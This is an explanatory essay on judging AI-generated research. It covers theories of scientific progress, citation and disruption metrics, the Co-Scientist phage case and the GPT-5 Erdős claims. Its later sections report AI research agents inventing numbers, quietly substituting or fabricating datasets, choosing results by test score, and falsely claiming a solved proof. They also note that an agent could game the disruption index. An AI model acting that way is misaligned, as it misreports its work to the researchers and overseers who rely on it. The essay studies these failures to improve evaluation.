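# How to judge the quality of AI-produced research without an agreed metric

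## Why research has no agreed measure of progress

Research evaluation means judging how good a piece of research is and how much it adds to what people know. Universities do it when they hire, journals when they choose papers, and governments when they award grants. All of them rely on the opinions of other researchers and on measures such as publication and citation counts, because nobody has found a way to measure an advance in knowledge directly. Research evaluation was already contentious when only humans did research, and it now has to cover the work of AI research agents, AI systems that carry out several steps of a research project by themselves, such as planning, running experiments and writing up.

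AI research agents propose hypotheses, analyse data, prove theorems and write whole papers. *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks*, a survey of systems released up to late 2025, shows that their makers judge them in ways that share no common scale. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, sent three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a conference workshop, where human reviewers scored one of them above the average acceptance threshold. Google used its AI co-scientist to generate biomedical hypotheses and tested three of them in the laboratory, with some success. FutureHouse, a research organisation, asked experts to check 102 statements from reports by its agent Kosmos, and they found 79.4% of them supported. Each result is evidence, but a workshop acceptance can't be converted into a percentage of supported statements.

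Much of the confusion comes from using "good" for four qualities. Truth is whether the claims are correct. Novelty is whether anyone knew them already. Importance is how much knowing them matters to other researchers or to the world outside science. Contribution to understanding is how far the work lets people explain or predict things they could not before. A result can have one of these qualities and lack the rest. Three of the seven discoveries that Kosmos's makers highlighted matched findings in human manuscripts that the system had no access to. Those matches are good evidence that Kosmos can reach true results, but they add little to human knowledge. The French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, based on unreliable observations. His claim was novel and would have been important if true, but N-rays do not exist.

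### Four accounts of scientific progress

The historian George Sarton held in 1936 that acquiring positive knowledge is the only human activity that truly accumulates and progresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) quotes this view and notes that many philosophers of science have since challenged the idea of steady accumulation. The history of atomic theory shows why. John Dalton took atoms to be indivisible. J.J. Thomson found that they contain electrons, which he thought were spread through a positively charged mass. Ernest Rutherford moved the positive charge into a nucleus, and Niels Bohr allowed the electrons only certain energies. All of these theories are strictly false, so science cannot have progressed by replacing false theories with true ones. Yet hardly anyone would want to return to an earlier one. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, compares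 four accounts of what the improvement was.

Karl Popper held that science progresses by getting closer to the truth. Ilkka Niiniluoto later expressed this mathematically. Let C* be the complete true description of the world, and let Tr(T, C*) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the possibilities allowed by a theory T match it. Replacing T with T′ is progress exactly when Tr(T′, C*) is greater than Tr(T, C*). Nobody knows C*, but a scientist can estimate Tr(T, C*) by working out how close T would be under each possible description of the world, weighting each figure by the probability of that description given the evidence, and adding them up. David Miller objects that the result depends on the language used to state the theories, so the same change of theory can count as progress in one language and as a step backward in another.

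Larry Laudan, building on Thomas Kuhn, defined scientific progress without reference to truth, because he thought truth was out of reach and wanted a standard that people could apply. On his account, science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, and leave fewer open, as judged by researchers working within the tradition. Alexander Bird objects with the example of Nicole Oresme, a medieval scholar who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory explaining how the blood did this would have solved a problem by Oresme's standards, but it would not have been progress, because the belief was false.

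Bird himself holds that science progresses when knowledge accumulates. Knowledge requires a belief that is true and justified by evidence, so a lucky guess doesn't count. If N-rays had turned out to exist, Blondlot's "discovery" would still not have been progress, because his observations gave him no good reason to believe in them. Dellsén argues instead that science progresses when understanding increases, which happens when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world than before. They need not have justified the theory they use, or even believe it.

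These accounts rank actual results differently. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid, using the kinetic theory of heat, which was highly speculative at the time. Another result is the finding that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the city's stork population. On Bird's account, the stork statistic is progress because it is true and well supported, while Einstein's explanation was not yet progress in 1905. Dellsén's account reverses the ranking, because the storks explain nothing about births. On Niiniluoto's account, both presumably count, because the statistic adds a truth and no falsehood, though Einstein's contribution would surely count for more. On Laudan's account, it depends on whether anybody had regarded the storks as a problem. An AI agent that searches a large dataset for correlations can produce truths like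 the stork statistic in almost any quantity, and whether they amount to a great deal of progress or none depends on the account one holds.

Predictive accuracy is not a sufficient measure of progress either. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, point out that the Earth-centred model of the heavens, with enough corrections added, predicted the motions of the planets about as accurately as the Sun-centred one. The Sun-centred model explained those motions far more simply, but a score based on accuracy alone would not have reflected that improvement.

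### What the usual proxies capture and miss

Philosophers still disagree about research progress, but institutions have to decide whom to hire and fund. They use proxies, which are countable things that stand in for a quality nobody can measure directly.

The crudest measure of progress is the number of papers, which tracks activity but not whether any of it mattered. Before plate tectonics, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no number of further papers in that vein would have equalled the discovery that continents move. Universities count papers anyway, because production is much easier to measure than progress.

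Citations come closer, since they record that somebody found a use for the work, but they don't record what that use was. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, stress that after fifty years of study there is still no accepted theory of why scientists cite what they cite. People cite to persuade as well as to credit earlier work. The value of a citation also changes over time. The median paper collected 2 citations in its first five years in the 1980s and 9 in the 2000s, according to figures in Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. And citations take years to arrive, so they are useless to an editor who has to decide about an AI-written paper this month.

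Prizes reflect the considered judgement of experts, usually with the benefit of hindsight, but they cover only a tiny share of research. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) analysed 10.7 million papers, of which fewer than 600 had a link to a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award, a Lasker Award or either of two lists of landmark papers. Prizes also tend to come long after the discovery, and the delay has grown. In 1970 about 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize had appeared in the preceding twenty years; by 2015 the share was 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report these figures, say the drop could mean either that great discoveries have become rarer or that recognition takes longer.

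The disruption index is a more ambitious attempt. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised it for patents in 2017, and other researchers soon applied it to papers. The idea is that a paper which overturns earlier work makes that work unnecessary, so later authors cite the new paper and stop citing its predecessors. To score a paper, one sorts later papers into groups. Let i be the number that cite the paper and none of its references, j the number that cite the paper together with at least one of its references, and k the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. Then

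D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

The score runs from −1, for work that purely consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that purely displaces it. Suppose six later papers cite the paper but none of its references, two cite both the paper and one of its references, and two cite only the references. The score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. If one of the references is famous and ten more papers cite that reference but not the paper, the score halves to 4 / 20 = 0.2, although nobody's opinion of the paper has changed. Or suppose that, in the first example, the paper's reference list is missing from the database. All eight papers that cite the paper now appear to cite none of its references, the other two are no longer counted, and the score rises to the maximum, 8 / 8 = 1.

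The index can capture differences in the kind of influence papers had, which citation counts don't show. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) compares two Nobel-winning papers that each drew more than a hundred citations within five years. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, which displaced an earlier model, scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's paper on a method for calculating the structure of electrons, which made existing theorems more useful, scores −0.22.

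The index misses a good deal, though. Larrègue and Gingras note that a paper with only three citations can score (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, though nobody would consider it a scientific revolution. When they relabelled a published chart of countries by their share of papers with positive scores, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. They suspect that small research systems, or authors who replace international references with local ones, produce high scores for reasons unrelated to originality. Zhou and colleagues tested eight versions of the index by measuring how often a randomly chosen honoured paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one, where chance would give 0.5. The original index averaged 0.47 across five kinds of honour, while a plain citation count averaged 0.95. None of the eight versions both beat chance for every kind of honour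 and improved on citations alone. The test is slightly unfair, since committees also honour work like Kohn and Sham's that was never meant to be disruptive, and Zhou and colleagues themselves call the choice of prizes expedient. Still, the results give a funder little reason to prefer the index to citations as a guide to importance.

### The dispute over declining disruption

One might expect experts at least to agree on whether the index has gone up or down. They don't.

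Park and colleagues computed the CD index, a citation-based measure of how disruptive a work is, for about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and for 3.9 million patents. The average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers barely changed while the literature grew much larger, so their share fell. The wording of titles also became less varied. Hundreds of media outlets reported the decline in disruptiveness, and it came up in US congressional hearings.

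In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) then reported a bug in the plotting software that Park and colleagues had used. It dropped the highest values from a chart, hiding 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1 but still counted in the averages. Without them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents. Holst and colleagues could not freely use Web of Science, the commercial database behind the original analysis of papers, so they examined a free one called SciSciNet. There, 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. They checked the originals of 100 of those papers and found reference lists in 93. They interpret the decline as mostly reflecting improvements in record-keeping.

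Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered that the bad records were in the critics' database. Of the 100 sampled papers, 48 also appear in Web of Science, and 45 of those have their references there. Of the part of the critics' sample that Park and colleagues could match to other records, a fifth was not research, and included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. They then applied the critics' statistical model, which has a separate term for papers without references, to the original data. They still found a decline in disruptiveness of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

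These results conflict less than the public statements about them, because most of the original fall can disappear while what remains is still large by some other measure. The adjusted decline of 0.082 is statistically solid but less than a quarter of the raw fall in the physical sciences. That comparison is rough because the model adjusts for other changes too. *Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. By then, the critique's title had softened from "are the hidden drivers" to "can partially drive". The critics' university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, nonetheless announced that almost the entire decline disappears, while INSEAD, Michael Park's business school, announced that the decline remains and is large.

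Petersen and colleagues raise a difficulty that no cleaning of records would remove. One can rewrite the formula as

D = [(i − j) / (i + j)] / [1 + k / (i + j)]

The top of this fraction always lies between −1 and 1, while k / (i + j) has no upper limit. That ratio grows as reference lists get longer, because a long list is more likely to include a famous paper that thousands of others cite. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) makes an earlier version of this argument and puts the average list at 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. So the index should drift towards 0 even if science stays as inventive as before. When Petersen and colleagues adjusted for this in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, disruption rose slightly after 2005, by an amount they regard as noise.

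*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Park, Leahey and Funk, responds by listing 105 studies, most of which report a decline, and objects that the period Petersen analyzes begins after the steepest part of the fall. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because so many of the studies apply the same family of indices to a handful of databases that a drift in the index would affect them all. The studies that avoid citations deserve more weight. One analysis of the text of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others cover car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints, though a decline in the originality of woodblock prints is weak evidence about physics.

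Some decline in the measured index seems likely. How much of it reflects a change in science is unresolved, partly because Web of Science is a closed database. The critics say they reconstructed the original dataset, but Funk told The Economist that they did it improperly.

### Goodhart's law and the price of a paper

All these proxies become less reliable once people or systems are rewarded for scoring well on them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this pattern in academic careers without using the name. Universities reward papers, so researchers write more of them and avoid risky projects that might yield a single paper after years of work. This increases the number of papers but may not increase progress.

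Until recently, a paper took a trained person weeks or months to produce, so its existence was evidence that somebody competent had thought the question worth the time. Editors and hiring committees relied on this evidence, usually without saying so. If an AI agent can write a paper overnight, the paper's existence no longer shows that anyone cared about the answer, and peer review, which is already inconsistent, has to screen out work that the time required used to discourage. FutureHouse estimated that a typical Kosmos run, which writes about 42,000 lines of code and reads about 1,500 papers, equals 4.1 months of an expert's work. The run indicates how much computing somebody paid for, but not the seriousness that four months of human work would suggest.

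Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, report a three-year surge in papers that analyse open health datasets, many with misleading or biologically implausible findings. Whatever share AI wrote, the surge shows how quickly the number of papers can grow once the data are free and the analysis is routine.

Easily produced papers make citation counts unreliable as well as paper counts, because each one can cite other papers with no extra effort. The disruption index is even easier to game. An agent rewarded for a high score could leave out its paper's references, and a single later citation would then give the paper a perfect score of 1.

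### Disputes about facts and disputes about value

Some of these disagreements would end if everyone had the same evidence. Anyone can open a hundred papers and see whether they contain references. Full access to the Web of Science records would settle the dispute over whether they have the same gaps as SciSciNet's. Laboratory tests would similarly settle whether an AI-generated hypothesis holds up.

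Other disagreements are about values, so more evidence would not settle them. Even if Park and Holst agreed on every citation since 1945, they could still disagree about whether science is worse off with more papers like Kohn and Sham's and fewer like Watson and Crick's. Dellsén argues that a theory of progress has to say which changes count as improvements, and that this is a normative question. Larrègue and Gingras find a similar value judgement in the research on disruption, which treats citing newer work as better. Sociologists, for example, still cite Karl Marx and Émile Durkheim heavily, and no dataset can determine whether they should cite newer work instead.

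Two assessors who give the same AI-written paper different marks for importance may disagree about what will happen, about how much different outcomes matter, or both. Asking each assessor what observation would change their mind helps to distinguish these disagreements. Estimates of how many patients a treatment would reach, or how many later experiments would depend on a new method, are predictions that events can prove wrong. Weighing a cure for a rare disease against a better theory of turbulence is a value judgement. Collecting more data will bring the assessors together only if they disagree about what will happen.

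## Deciding which claim to test

Nobody can test the statement "AI advances science" as it stands. An enthusiast can point to a correct result and a sceptic to a trivial one, and neither example refutes the other. The first step is therefore to replace it with a claim that an observation could show to be false. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an independent audit of Kosmos in radiation biology, takes this rule from Popper. The auditors treated the agent's outputs as preliminary hypotheses, chose three, and gave each a quantitative test it could fail.

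Claims about the AI system need the same treatment. People who say that an AI made a discovery usually mean some mixture of the following:

1. The result is correct.
2. It is new.
3. It matters.
4. The AI produced it without decisive human help.
5. The system does this reliably.
6. People would not have got there as soon without it.

It is easy to have good evidence for the first claim and to talk as if it covered all six.

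### The evidence each claim needs

To check that a result is correct, someone has to go through the proof, rerun the analysis or do the experiment, as with any research. Judging its importance requires predicting its effects and deciding how valuable they would be.

Judging novelty requires deciding whose prior knowledge counts and then searching it. A result can be new to the AI system, new to the published literature or new to everyone. Withholding an answer from the system establishes only that the result is new to the system. The search must also check each claim separately, because a proposal can mix borrowed ideas with original ones. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) describes an automated checker that does this. Given 100 proposals that each contained one borrowed contribution, it accepted 91 as partly new, while the best existing checker, which judges each proposal as a whole,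 accepted 76.

The evidence for autonomy is a record of who did what. Human help is decisive if the result would not have appeared without it, and it can come at any point, whether in choosing the question, supplying background, picking the best of many outputs or correcting a mistake. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises autonomy on a six-level scale, from 0, where AI is an ordinary calculating tool, to 5, where a system picks important problems and produces knowledge about them with no human in the discovery process. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses five levels and puts both Google's Co-Scientist and Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 at level 2, where AI carries out substantial parts of the work but people verify and accept it. On the six-level scale, level 2 means that the system joins several scientific tasks into one workflow, so "level 2" is ambiguous without the name of the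 scale.

A single level of autonomy also hides differences between the stages of a project. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, produced all the mathematical content of a paper on eigenweights, a family of constants in number theory. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the work as completely autonomous, but Aletheia was autonomous only in solving the problem, which the research team had chosen. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which examines AI-assisted work in information theory, handles such cases better because it describes four stages separately, from formulating a question to explaining the answer. Separate descriptions can show, for example, that an AI did nearly all of the solving while people checked every step.

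None of these scales determines who deserves credit. Someone who asked a brilliant question may deserve most of it even if an AI did everything afterwards, and two people who agree on every entry in the record can still disagree about that. But the record can keep them from also arguing about the facts. Researchers need to keep their prompts and the system's outputs from the start, because few people can reconstruct months later which idea came from whom.

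To judge how reliable a system is, readers need to know the total number of attempts, including failures. Without it, they can't tell ten successes in twelve attempts from ten in a thousand. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 avoided this problem. Mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems with a one-week limit, and Aletheia solved six, a 60% success rate on that set.

The claim that people would have taken longer without the AI is the hardest to support, because nobody can observe the same project done both ways. Supporting it requires a comparison, such as one between similar teams working on similar questions with and without the system. An expert's guess at how long the work would have taken without the AI is weaker evidence, but it is often the only kind available.

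### A template for the claim

A claim precise enough to fail has seven parts.

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | The model, its version and its tools, including any web access |
| Task | The exact question, and who chose it |
| Human help | Background, hints, corrections, and any selection among outputs |
| Budget | Computing cost, elapsed time and hours of expert work |
| Number of attempts | Every run, including failures and abandoned tasks |
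| Standard | What counts as success, and who decides |
| Comparison | Other AI systems, experts without AI, or the existing literature |

It is best to choose the standard and the comparison before the run, because afterwards someone can always find a standard that the result meets.

### Co-Scientist and the superbugs

The best-known claim of an AI discovery in biology concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and largely determines which species the phage can infect. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, of Imperial College London, study stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread much as phages do and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but has no genes for tails. Penadés's team had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in several species and could not explain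 how they crossed between species, since most tails attach to only a narrow range of bacteria.

*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski et al., 2025) gives the team's answer, which is that bursting cells release cf-PICI heads without tails, and these heads then pick up spare tails from phages that infect other species. To test this, the team mixed tailless heads from *Klebsiella* bacteria with loose phage tails from *E. coli*. The combined particles could inject their DNA into different species, depending on the tail.

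The team put the question to Co-Scientist while their results were still secret. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) attributes the secrecy to a pending patent. In an interview republished by the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Costa recalls first asking the system about conjugation, another way bacteria exchange DNA. It returned five hypotheses, and the researchers realised that checking even the top one would take many months. Penadés then suggested a question they had already answered.

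Co-Scientist received the question and a little published background. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, the first of which was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so startled that he emailed Google to ask whether it had accessed his computer, which it had not.

The main objection is that much of the answer was already in print, and Co-Scientist took one short step from there. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) gave half of the answer in its title, and Penadés was one of the paper's senior authors. The paper also notes that related cf-PICIs occur in very distantly related bacteria, which an exceptionally broad host range could explain. Biologists had known for decades that tails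 determine hosts. So if an element needs only a tail to spread and is found in many hosts, it probably uses many different tails.

Penadés concedes nearly all of this. In the interview he says that the pieces were all there and that his team had held the relevant data for years. But he replies that the experts who knew the pieces best still failed to connect them. Like others in the field, they assumed that particles leave a burst cell complete, with their tails attached, so they never looked for heads and tails that join outside it. The blog post *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, by a microbial ecologist, notes that the team gave the same information to seven other AI systems, including OpenAI's deep research tool and DeepSeek-R1, and none proposed the interaction with tails.

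The reply is persuasive about how difficult the step was, but the comparison with other systems is weaker than it looks. Co-Scientist ran for days and the others for minutes, so nobody can tell whether its design or its longer running time made the difference. The reply is less persuasive about how much the system understood. Co-Scientist gave the final picture without the mechanism, and when the team asked how such particles could form, it gave an answer that Penadés called "crap". The test has a problem too, because the people who wrote the question and chose the background already knew the answer, and it is hard to keep such knowledge from affecting what one includes.

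Of the six claims, correctness has the strongest support, at least for the general idea, because the team's experiments support it independently. The claim of importance also has support, since *Cell*, a selective journal, published the finding, and Costa hopes that interchangeable tails will let phage therapies target a wider range of bacteria.

Co-Scientist's conclusion was not new in the strict sense, because the team already knew the answer. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, therefore write that the system "recapitulated" the discovery. The weaker claim, that Co-Scientist reached a conclusion its sources did not state, does hold up. Co-Scientist also suggested that cf-PICIs might spread by conjugation, which the team had never considered and has begun to investigate. Of the system's outputs, this suggestion has the best chance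 of being new in the strict sense, but nobody has reported confirming it.

The system was autonomous only in generating and ranking the hypotheses. People chose the question, supplied the background, recognised the right answer and had already done the experiments that proved it. Google never advertised more than this. Its launch announcement in February, *We're launching a new AI system for scientists* (2025), described a collaborative tool that was "not meant to automate the scientific process".

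A single question cannot establish reliability. Penadés thinks both sides were lucky because this problem suited the system so well. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues also asked experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. The average of the ranks 1 to 4 is 2.5, so the lead was small, and the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions from such a small test.

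The remaining claim is about speed. According to Google DeepMind's account, the insight would have saved the team years if they had had it at the start. This may well be true, because Penadés says that the team already had the strains and the mutants and lacked only the idea. But the case can't show it, since the team found the answer first. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* describes a topic that the team had pondered for over ten years. Those ten years aren't comparable to Co-Scientist's two days, because they included finding the explanation and gathering the evidence for it, whereas the two days produced an untested hypothesis. If the team had received the five hypotheses early on, they would still have had to pick the right one from five that, according to Penadés, all made sense, and then do the experiments. A better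 test of speed would start from a question that nobody has answered, as Google's separate test on liver fibrosis did.

The result is still impressive. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) conclude that AI can act as a "creative engine". The case supports this conclusion if "creative engine" means that the system can make a connection specialists overlooked, but it doesn't show how often the system does so.

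### GPT-5 and the "open" Erdős problems

In October 2025, a much weaker claim went wrong because of a single word. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to catalogue them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he hoped that modern techniques would solve the more obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting problems at the limits of what mathematicians know. The catalogue has since become an informal test of AI. When the research group Epoch AI announced a more rigorous benchmark based on it, the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

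The mathematician Mark Sellke credited GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, with ten of the problems "listed as open" and with partial progress on another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, made a stronger claim. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

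The word "open" covered two claims. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom as saying that on his site it meant "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." Most readers would take it to mean that nobody had solved the problem. Sellke's phrase was accurate because it described the problem's status in a catalogue, while Weil's described its status in mathematics. The verb "find" was also ambiguous, since one can find a solution by working it out or by looking it up. GPT-5 had looked up the solutions in papers that Bloom did not know about.

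The solutions may all be correct, but the claim that they are new is false, because GPT-5 found them in existing papers. Its reliability is unknown, because Weil listed ten successes and eleven partial successes in his post without giving the number of problems GPT-5 had tried.

A different claim, that an AI system had found solutions the catalogue's maintainer had missed, was true and deserved more attention than it got. Finding such solutions helps people distinguish neglected problems from hard ones. Some critics also overstated their case. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had supplied references, and Weil, not the model, had presented them as new solutions.

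If OpenAI's researchers had filled in the template before posting, they would have seen the problem. Under "standard", they would have had to choose between "a valid solution to a problem on Bloom's list" and "the first valid solution by anyone", and the second requires a literature search.

### How long the argument will last

Four months before the Erdős episode, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted disputes of this kind. The commentary responded to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had said that top scientists credited the company's newest models with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". Its author doubted that anyone would soon demonstrate this beyond dispute, because "useful" and even "novel" are fuzzy in practice. Anyone can get a correct new result by chaining a few known facts together, but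 interesting results are scarce, and what researchers find interesting depends partly on taste and fashion. The author therefore expected a "messy middle ground" in which some experts call an AI's ideas groundbreaking, others call them obvious, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Credit would also be hard to assign as researchers passed their ideas back and forth through language models.

The two sides in the Co-Scientist case accept the same facts but disagree about what they show. Google DeepMind presents the case as one where the team could have saved years, while the 2023 paper makes Co-Scientist's contribution look like a short inference. *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I* describes Co-Scientist's outputs as more like research directions than hypotheses.

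The commentary expected an early breakthrough to be most likely in pure mathematics, because a computer can verify a proof. It was right about the field, but progress came sooner than it predicted. AI systems have since settled several famous open problems, some with proofs that computers have checked, and nobody can seriously dispute that those answers are correct or that the questions were open.

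The commentary also proposed a more demanding test, which is to produce a new concept that makes people say "I get it now" and lets them build on it. It is harder to settle whether AI has passed that test. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* counts Aletheia's work on eigenweights as a conceptual discovery because the agent recognised a link to representation theory, a different branch of mathematics. A computer can check that the link holds, but other mathematicians have to find out whether it helps them understand anything else.

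## Checking whether the results are true

An assessor with limited time should begin with the cheapest checks, because many errors come to light long before anybody needs a laboratory. In rough order of cost, the checks are:

1. Trace each reported number to the log, the automatic record of what the system did, including its failed attempts.
2. Rerun the code from a clean start and compare the output with the paper.
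3. Search the code and logs for test data that the system used during development, and for results that it left out.
4. Repeat the analysis on data that the system never had.
5. Test the claim in the laboratory.

Checking logs and code can establish only that the system did the work as described. A study can pass all of these checks and still reach a false conclusion, which only new data or a new experiment can reveal. Specialists who grade such work can turn the checks into a rubric, a written list of conditions that they verify one by one.

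### Logs and code

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (February 2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart reported an early independent test of Sakana's first AI Scientist. They gave the system a small program that recommends films and had it pursue twelve ideas for improving the program, two of which they supplied. Five experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

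One paper compared a lower-energy way of evaluating a model with the standard way. The AI system planned to try four settings, from 2 to 5, but its code kept the setting at 2 throughout and never reran the standard method. The paper still reported that the lower-energy method did better, which is impossible because that method can at best match the standard result. Anyone who opened the code could have found the fixed setting. Another paper presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of energy efficiency, although memory use had gone up. Tracing the numbers would not have exposed that mistake, because the paper drew the wrong conclusion from them.

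The system ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, so these failure rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. But the recommendation that Beel and colleagues drew from them is still relevant. They want AI-generated studies to come with the prompts, every change to the code and the abandoned runs. Human researchers rarely keep such a complete record, but a computer can easily do so.

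Newer systems still need someone to read those records closely. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for proofs together, describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly reported that it had solved a problem. Three AI models then reviewed the attempt. Two rejected it on mathematical grounds, while the third returned only a technical error. The software stored that error as another rejection, so the result looked the same as a unanimous verdict. The attempt deserved rejection anyway, but a correct proof could also be marked as rejected because of a technical error, and a reader would need the full log to find out why.

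### How many claims to check

Checking everything would often cancel out the time the AI saved. Kosmos's makers assume that an expert needs two hours to carry out one data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At those rates, redoing a typical run of 166 analyses and 1,500 papers would take 707 hours, the same four months of work that the run supposedly replaces.

The alternative is a random sample. Suppose that a share q of the claims is wrong and that an assessor checks n of them. Each claim has a probability of 1 − q of being right, so all n are right with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability of catching at least one wrong claim is therefore

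1 − (1 − q)^n

If 5% of claims are wrong, checking 45 randomly chosen claims gives about a 90% chance (1 − 0.95^45) of finding at least one error. At two hours per claim, that takes 90 hours. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires checking 230 claims. If 20% are wrong, checking ten gives an 89% chance.

The formula requires claims to be chosen at random from the whole body of claims. Errors tend to cluster, since one faulty script can make a dozen numbers wrong, so an assessor who checks 45 claims from one report learns little about the agent's other reports. The assessor must also recognise every wrong claim in the sample. One who misses half of them needs to check 91 claims instead of 45. A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because if 2% of all claims were wrong, a sample of 45 would still contain no errors 40% of the time.

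Sampling each type of claim separately also helps. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (November 2025) broke down the accuracy of 102 expert-checked statements by type. The experts did their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or sources, and marked each statement as supported or refuted.

| Type of statement | Supported | Count implied by the percentage |
|---|---|---|
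| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Synthesis statements interpret the data and the literature together, and they are usually what a reader wants from a report. With only nineteen of them, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The makers also chose the three reports that the statements came from. Even so, an assessor with time to check only one type of statement should probably check the synthesis statements.

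Kosmos's work on cooled mouse brains shows that an interpretation can be unsupported even when the calculations are sound. Its figures for the 15 most affected molecules matched those of the original human analysis almost perfectly. But Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making new molecules from scratch. As Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, that conclusion needs measurements over time, and the dataset covered only a single point in time.

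### Test data and selective reporting

Machine-learning researchers set aside test data to measure how well a finished method works on new examples. If they use those data while developing the method, the final score will be too high. In September 2025, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed tests to catch this and related faults in two systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's AI Scientist-v2.

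Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have been in either system's training data. The systems had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers then secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would mean that something had gone wrong. AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another.

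In these runs the system had used a subset of the data or made up its own, rather than looking at the test answers, and it sometimes didn't disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. Readers would have assumed the scores came from the full supplied data.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems chose which results to report. They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and swapped the test scores, so that the candidate with the best development results now had the worst test score. Before the swap, AI Scientist-v2 picked the candidate with the best development results 82% of the time and never picked the one with the worst. After the swap, it picked the one with the best development results 31.5% of the time and the one with the worst 49% of the time. It was choosing largely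 by test score, which inflates the reported result because the highest test score is partly due to luck.

Both systems ran on models that are now old. Newer models may well swap datasets less often, but better models would not remove the selection problem, which comes from a design that gave the scoring step access to the test results.

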